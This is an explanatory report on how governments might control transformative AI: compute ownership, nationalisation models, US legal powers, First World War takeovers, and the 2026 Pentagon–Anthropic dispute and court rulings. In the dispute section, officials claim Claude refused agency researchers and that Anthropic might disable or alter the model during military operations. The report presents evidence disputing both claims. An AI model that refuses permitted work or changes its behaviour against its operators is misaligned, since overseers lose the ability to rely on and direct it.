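# How states would organise around transformative AI: control, stockpiling and access to capabilities

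## What would a state be trying to control?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky made this comparison in a 2016 definition, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists alongside three others. All four are loose because they don't specify what would count as a change on that scale. Dafoe wrote in 2018 of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The potential change in power makes transformative AI a matter for governments, because whoever controls it could gain a large economic and military advantage over those who do not.

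Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. By autumn 2026 they were in mass use, with OpenAI alone serving around a billion people, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Demand has grown fastest for programming and for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job of many steps instead of answering a question. Governments also test the models' abilities in cyber operations. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that a joint US-UK assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly behind the newest US models in this area.

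It is still a supposition that AI will have an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, but the spending on it is already real. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP, and argued that this investment could keep growing at its recent pace for long only if AI began to speed up the whole economy.

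### The production chain

A state can control AI only by controlling chips, buildings, people, files and services. These have different owners, and trying to seize them, copy them or keep them from someone else has different results for each.

The chain begins with compute, the computing power that AI companies use to train and run their models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Nvidia, a US firm, designed the chips that supply more than 60% of the world's compute, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. TSMC of Taiwan makes the advanced wafers and packages the processors with their memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The US government therefore has legal authority over the designers, but it could not seize the factories or quickly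 replace them. The United States imported more than $450 billion of computer hardware and semiconductors in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* warns that the new plants planned in the country could take several years to shift production there.

Copying this link is slow. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, trace the difficulty to lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, which China has struggled either to make or to import. Blocking works better than copying or seizing, though it leaks: Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the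 country's compute. (The H100 serves as the common unit. One "H100-equivalent" is as much peak computing speed as one H100 delivers.)

Data centres are the easiest link to seize physically, because they are large, fixed and dependent on the grid. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee, held 200,000 chips in March 2025 and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. If the trend holds, the largest single cluster in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to limit growth before chips or money do. That gives some leverage to whoever grants permits and grid connections, but only host countries have it, and there are few of them. Epoch AI's count from customs records puts about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

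A chip's location does not determine who uses it. Chinese companies rent capacity abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* attributes roughly a fifth of China's compute supply to this remote access. AI data centres also serve purposes other than frontier AI. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other companies' cloud services or the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. A government that seized Meta's or Google's data centres would therefore also take over many ordinary commercial services.

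Of the things a state might try to control, research staff are the hardest to take by force, because they can resign or move abroad after it seizes their offices. Hiring them is not much easier. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023), a study for the think tank RAND, listed the US government's inability to pay competitive salaries among the reasons it understood AI less well than the companies did. Competition for researchers has since intensified, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages.

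Training turns these ingredients into a model. The chips process huge quantities of data, typically for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. AI companies do this on hardware they own or rent. A government can stop a training run by order or by cutting the power, and a run on the largest clusters would be hard to hide. This control is limited, though, because companies can spread a run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Final training runs are also the smaller part of the research effort. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a ban on large runs alone would have left most of that work untouched.

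Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. The company that trained the model normally keeps the file on guarded servers. A state could demand a copy without depriving the company of its own, and a spy could take one without anybody noticing. If the developer has published the file, as with an open-weight model, no government can recall the copies.

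Even if a model's weights are well guarded, a developer can copy the model through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only an ordinary user's access. Heffernan reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation cuts this lead to around 6.5 months. These figures are modelled estimates, and China's embassy has called distillation accusations against the company behind Kimi K3 entirely unfounded. If the estimates are even roughly right, guarding the weights protects only part of their value.

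Inference, which means running a trained model to do work, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Whoever operates the servers decides who can log in, so inference is the easiest link to block for individual customers, and the easiest to reopen. A government can give orders to the AI company, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026, or to the cloud companies, which sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Neither kind of order would stop people with suitable hardware from running open-weight models.

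Finally, a state might try to control the work that AI produces, such as software, research results, designs and advice. Customers hold most of this work. The AI company holds the rest, especially when it uses a model before releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. Some of the work is as easy to copy as model weights, since anyone who has read a mathematical proof or a drug formula can pass it on. Other work, such as watching a network for intruders, has to be done anew each time, so a state can withhold it by ending the service.

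### Who pays for it and who owns it

Private companies hold most of this chain and are paying for its growth. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four US technology firms with the largest capital expenditure, plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's 30 October tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon accounts for $220 billion of it, Google for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. The totals cover all capital spending, but most of the money goes into chips and server sites. This spending has begun to strain even these firms. Amazon, Google and Meta together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A state that took over these companies would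 have to fund the spending itself. The shortfall might also make the companies more willing than they were a year ago to listen to a state that merely offered money.

The best available estimate of the private share of large AI clusters comes from Pilz and colleagues' dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset captures only 10–20% of world capacity, so the shift towards private ownership is much more certain than the exact percentages. The dataset probably understates the private share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. In June 2023 the leading system was still Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, with hardware worth about $600 million. Less than two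 years later it was the privately owned Colossus, with hardware worth $7 billion.

Ownership of AI compute is both private and concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (the four above and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This counts against Pavel and colleagues' 2023 argument that AI has no obvious inputs for a government to regulate because computing power is widely available to companies large and small. Their argument still holds for methods and published weights, but no longer for frontier compute.

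The companies best known for their models mostly rent the hardware they use. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of compute use with its account of who owns the hardware, *AI Chip Owners*.

| AI developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
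| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly the parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly the parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

A government could bring OpenAI or Anthropic to a halt without acting against either company directly, by giving orders to the few companies that rent them computing capacity. It could also rent capacity itself, since much of the private supply is available to rent.

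Keeping a commanding share of compute would be harder. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If world capacity kept growing at that rate, a government that seized every AI chip in existence and bought no more would hold less than a tenth of the total after two years. To keep control of compute, a state would have to keep buying it or control those who do.

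### What governments want from it

Governments have at least four aims that bear on AI. One is military security, which includes the fear that a rival will reach some decisive capability first. In one of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, China makes a breakthrough that US leaders did not foresee. Another aim is revenue and growth, from the taxes and exports of AI companies and from the productivity of everyone who uses their models.

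Governments also want to stay in power. Every leader needs the support of some group, which political scientists call the winning coalition. It may be a few generals and party officials or a large part of the electorate. AI could help a leader reward that group and monitor or persuade everyone else.

The remaining aim is standing relative to rivals. Unlike a government that seeks only growth, one that cares about rank may accept a loss if its rival loses more, or pay heavily for something it could buy more cheaply abroad. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. Many other governments now seek AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run and use AI without another country's permission. One estimate puts the cost of cloud and AI sovereignty for Europe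 at close to $600 billion over ten years, about 30% of the EU's budget for that period.

These aims conflict when a state decides whether to let a company sell its best model to the public. Selling it widely helps growth because more firms become more productive and the company earns money to build its next model. But the customers may include people planning a cyberattack, or a foreign competitor that uses the outputs for distillation. If the Institute for Progress is right, distillation alone cuts the United States' lead by about half. In a country whose rulers fear their own population, the customers will also include the opposition, which gets the same help with writing and organising as the government. Restricting the model to the army and a few trusted firms removes much of that danger, but it also gives up much of the growth and some of the revenue that would have paid for staying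 ahead.

How a government weighs these aims shapes three choices. The first is who controls development: private companies under more or less supervision, or the state itself. The second is what to hold in reserve against a shortage, an embargo or a contest, which is difficult when chips age quickly and newer models surpass old weights. The third is who gets access to the models and their work, at home and abroad.

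## Would governments take over AI development or steer private companies?

The US government cannot outbuild the AI companies at its current spending. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government in that position can either take over what the companies have built or leave it in private hands and steer the companies.

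The table lists ways governments can steer private AI companies, from the lightest to the heaviest, and ends with outright takeover. The precedents come from *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), which lists thirteen sets of measures the US government could use.

| Form of control | What the state gains | What the company still decides | US precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Shared research or an early look at models | Whether to continue | Human Genome Project |
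| Contract | A product built for its own needs | What it sells to everyone else | Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
| Licence | A veto over training or sale | Daily management | Approval of medicines |
| Embedded officials | Constant knowledge from inside | Most things, unless the officials get votes | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Shareholding | Profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Whatever the state cannot outvote | General Motors, 2009 |
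| Full ownership | Everything the company owns | Nothing | Conrail, 1976 |
| Single state project | All frontier development in one organisation | Work below the frontier | Manhattan Project |

A government can combine these forms and need not go through them in order. More ownership does not always bring more control. A state can block a sale or a closure with a single golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions. A large holding of non-voting shares brings in money but gives the state no say over what the company builds.

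### A state project, gradual control or a monopoly on chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. He expects more spending, more computing power and better methods to produce AGI within a few years, followed by superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Military competition would then depend on superintelligence. He thinks no start-up could handle it, so the state would step in, as it did with the atomic bomb. He was especially worried about theft, and warned that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

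In a June 2024 interview quoted in the newsletter *Control Plane*, Aschenbrenner said the project would look like a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, which is less like a seizure than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Others have taken the comparison more literally. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how the government could set up such a program and how it might fail.

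Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to increase its control over AI companies gradually. In their model, national security concerns grow as AI improves, and officials respond to each concern with the least drastic measure that will resolve it. They call this process soft nationalisation and regard full ownership as a last resort, partly because of the expense. When they wrote, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia about $3 trillion. Cheng and Katzke also think US officials believe that private competition keeps the country ahead. In their hypothetical scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia recruit top researchers away in 2027, and the US government restricts where those researchers may work and places liaison officers in the companies. When China develops swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, the government adds security clearances, permits for advanced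 chips and government seats on company boards. In the most extreme scenario, a 2035 discovery makes bioweapons easy to design, and the government buys one biotech start-up but leaves the AI industry in private hands.

One reader of the essay objected that these obstacles matter only if officials see AI as a normal technology. If officials became convinced that superintelligence would decide the fate of the country, they would find a way round the law and the cost. The authors replied that officials would need perhaps three to five years to become that concerned and would try milder measures in the meantime. They also doubted that ownership would add much once the government controlled the uses it cared about. Who is right depends on how quickly officials become alarmed compared with how quickly AI improves. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise says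 that total state control would depend on how governments perceive the risk and on leaps in AI development.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to run a single project safely, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. She also describes how a government could create one without a formal takeover. It would compel chip suppliers and cloud companies to serve its own project first, and would control how they distributed their remaining supply. Other AI companies would keep their shareholders, staff and existing models, but could not get enough computing power to train a new frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially exposed because they rent most of their hardware. She notes that a literal reading of US law appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress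 or the courts.

Her design is meant to ensure that such a project can stop. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding power to approve or refuse new training runs. Technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a team separate from the managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the board would depend on the government that wanted the project to win.

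### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing a US president has to an existing tool for steering AI companies. Congress passed it during the Korean War and has renewed it for limited periods since. Under the Act, an agency can give a purchase order a priority rating if it decides the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. A supplier able to fill the order must normally accept it, deliver it ahead of unrated orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rated order for cloud computing could therefore also give the cloud company priority when it buys chips. The government pays for what it receives, and the Act protects the supplier from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

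The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. A plan to deprive rival AI companies of chips would have to pass this test.

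These powers are better suited to demanding computing time than to demanding a different model. Suppliers can generally reject orders for things they do not supply, and a company could argue that a model retrained to drop its refusals is a new product. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of an AI company, points out that it is unclear whether the government can compel a firm to make a new product, even a ventilator. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service.

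If the government takes property instead of buying it, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, which usually means market value. Taking a company such as Nvidia would cost trillions of dollars. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court extended this protection to trade secrets. The government might therefore owe money for copying a company's secret model weights, even though the company would still have them.

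Diverting chips could be much cheaper. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output of steel plate, and a firm with a contract to buy some of it below the market price sued for its loss. The Supreme Court refused compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. An AI company that lost its rented chips to a priority order might also be refused compensation.

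The president also needs legal authority to take property. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He relied on his general powers as president rather than on a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over OpenAI outright would therefore probably need a new law.

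### The railways and telephones under federal control

In 1916, during the First World War, the US Congress passed an army funding law that allowed the president to take over transport in wartime. President Wilson used it in December 1917, when railway congestion was holding up coal and war supplies. The government took possession and use of the lines, while the shareholders kept their shares. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, became director general of the railways. He pooled freight cars and terminals, cut duplicate passenger trains, and raised both wages and fares. He later removed the railway presidents from operational control, but most of the people who ran the trains stayed in their jobs.

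In March 1918 Congress agreed to pay each railway company a yearly sum based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification. The railways cost the Treasury more than $1 billion during federal control. The unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners on 1 March 1920 and gave the federal regulator wider powers over rates and mergers.

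The telephone takeover was shorter. Congress authorised it in July 1918, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long supported public ownership, controlled the telephone and telegraph networks from August. He left the companies' managers in place and compensated the owners by contract. He also raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for new connections. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike for higher pay and won it. The government returned the networks to the companies at the end of July 1919, with the higher rates still in place.

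Both takeovers show that a government can temporarily run a private industry without buying it, as long as Congress agrees. They are a weaker guide to AI. A railway's past income was a workable basis for compensation, but an AI company that loses money while it grows has no past profits to average, so a court would have to value the profits it expects to make. Railways and telephones also used settled technology that existing staff could keep running under government control, whereas a frontier AI company has to keep developing new technology.

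### Whether the state could keep the staff

jhallard makes the dependence on staff the main limit on coercion. Researchers at frontier companies are scarce, often rich, and free under California law to join a competitor. Much of what they know exists in no document. Meta's expensive hiring drive had still not returned it to the leading group when jhallard wrote in early 2026, which suggests that money alone doesn't recreate a successful team.

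The essay imagines a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the best within months. It then demands the newest model, finds that it refuses some military requests, and forces the company to remove the refusals. A few senior researchers resign, investors lower the company's value, and the company can no longer afford the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind the frontier. jhallard invented the details, and the scenario depends on competitors remaining free to hire the people who leave. If the government put every company under the same rules, researchers would have fewer places to go, though they could still leave the country or work less hard.

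The essay then acknowledges that automation would undermine its own argument. AI companies are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. If they succeed, control will shift from researchers to the executives who direct the automated work, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. jhallard argues that a company in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much easier to run like a defence contractor than one that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government that waits might therefore get control without wrecking the company. But nobody knows whether the last few dozen researchers are replaceable, and if they aren't, they could keep their leverage indefinitely.

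### One project or several?

Even if a government could merge the leading AI companies, doing so would probably be harmful on balance, according to Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which stresses how uncertain this conclusion is.

Security against theft is one of the better reasons to centralise. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and access to the best government protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research suggesting that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Forethought replies that the government could give or require the same protection at several companies. A single project would also be a more valuable target, and might employ so many people in so many buildings that it was no easier to defend. Forethought concludes that centralising would do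 more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to keep trying.

A single project would also remove the pressure to release a model before a domestic competitor does, and would reduce the number of organisations that could make a disastrous mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23%. However, this calculation overstates the benefit of centralisation, because companies that use similar methods would tend to fail in similar ways, and a single rushed project could be more dangerous than any of the five. Forethought adds that regulation could slow a domestic race, and that competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's systems and want to look responsible.

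A single government project should be easier to stop because it has one decision-maker. If pooling the companies' computing power gave the United States a longer lead, it could also use some of that lead to work on safety. But merging large organisations brings bureaucracy, and a rival might respond by speeding up. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause just when the project was about to succeed.

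Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has the expertise to expose another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell its best models. A single project would have no competitor and would be closer to the president, so a small group could more easily misuse it, even for a coup. Supporters can answer that Congress could build in checks, for example by letting many firms adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Forethought accepts that this would help but regards it as less secure than competition, because a government can reverse its own policy, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought's position seems stronger, because the checks would have to restrain the project when it was most powerful.

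Some people support centralisation because they think it will happen anyway and want it to be planned well. One of their arguments is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought responds that if a single project earned more than twice its training costs, a second could enter the market, take half the revenue and still cover the same costs. This assumes that total revenue stays the same, but two competitors would probably cut prices, so the threshold would probably be higher. Even so, high costs are a better reason to expect a few projects than to expect only one.

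Some arrangements fall in between. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies to adapt and sell. Or several companies could continue on their own but need a central body's approval before training a much stronger model. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either system matters more than the number of projects.

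### Advocates and opponents in 2026

By 2026 the argument had reached national politics, and much of it was about money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI, with the shares held in a public wealth fund (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mused in March that it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that advocates of nationalisation had the momentum (Fortune, 2026).

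The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026, argues for nationalisation because of AI's dangers. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few very rich men should not control it. He points out that some AI researchers publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and keep building. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if the two companies fail in the market, the government should take them over and run them for the public good. The takeover would then be cheaper, because compensation depends on market value.

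The left is divided over nationalising AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for going further than the senator's plan. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the same magazine, argues that employers use AI to cheapen labour and that a change of owner would not change this.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalisation and partial government stakes. He expects officials to protect the firms they part-own, and firms to compete for political favour instead of customers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set US airline fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, appointed to reform the board, concluded that it served the airlines so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. Thierer also fears that officials would use a stake to influence what models tell people. His most direct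 evidence is that the Trump administration recently used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes public stakes and called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

The US Steel case supports Thierer's claim that even a small holding can give politicians a say in business decisions. But the alternatives he prefers, broad taxes and general regulation, mainly address the demand to share the profits. They do less to address Aschenbrenner's concern that a private company cannot keep a foreign state from stealing its models, a problem that a 50% stake wouldn't solve either.

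### Building the capacity before choosing

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments build up the ability to regulate AI before deciding how much to regulate it. They consider it possible that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years, but are deeply uncertain about what form it will take and how best to govern it. Strict rules adopted now might be badly designed or drive development abroad. But a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to hire experts, write rules and learn how the systems work.

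This means requiring companies to report on their frontier models, protecting employees who disclose dangers, and creating secure channels for sharing information with allies. Governments would also build the capacity to test models before release, write standards for guarding model weights, and adopt legal definitions they can update quickly. Winter and Bullock argue that taxpayers would bear most of the cost and that the burden on companies would be negligible. A negligible burden is plausible for reporting, but less so for mandatory testing that could delay a release.

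The plan's main attraction is that it is compatible with either a state project or private development. But it is less neutral than it looks, because many of its measures appear on Cheng and Katzke's list of ways to increase state control. A government with detailed reports on every frontier model would be better placed both to regulate the companies and to take them over. Whistleblower protections work only while enough people inside the companies can see what is going on, and jhallard expects automation to reduce their number.

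## What has the United States government done so far to control AI companies?

By December 2026 the US government had used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly military procurement and export control, and had asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. It had not taken over any of them. The government's most forceful measures were against Anthropic, first because it would not accept the military's terms for using its models, and later because officials thought two of its new models were too dangerous to leave on sale.

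### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute, and defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract for both prohibitions, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

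In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

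Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

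Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He did not carry out the other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Such an order would have been an informative test of the law, because the government could have asked for the same model on different terms instead of a new product.

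Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also said that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the same position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

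Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, undercuts the memo's technical claims. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each model before using it. A model could still refuse a task because of its original training, so this evidence does not fully answer Thayer.

Agencies began complying on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that cancelled or suspended their use of Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering to selected organisations for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency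 and NASA began using it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

The White House has since made the principle behind the dispute part of its wider policy. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and asked it to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command.

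### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. The older statute, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers more broadly to the risk that "any person" might do so.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the older statute and the Constitution. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute did not authorise banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

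The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, after weighing possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Act does not require hostile intent, and that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the Act did require malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope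 Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent. On the facts, it disagreed with Lin mainly about why the government had acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court saw a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's reading fits the government's documents better, since Michael listed hostility in the press among his reasons and was still negotiating after the designation.

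The appeals court's evidence of danger also looks weak. The court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. The refusals in Lin's record came from the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used instead of the government version. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the operation. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. If its reading of the law stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude any company whose model might refuse a military task.

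Both rulings apply for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures against Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still exclude the company from its own contracts under the 2018 Act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

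### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

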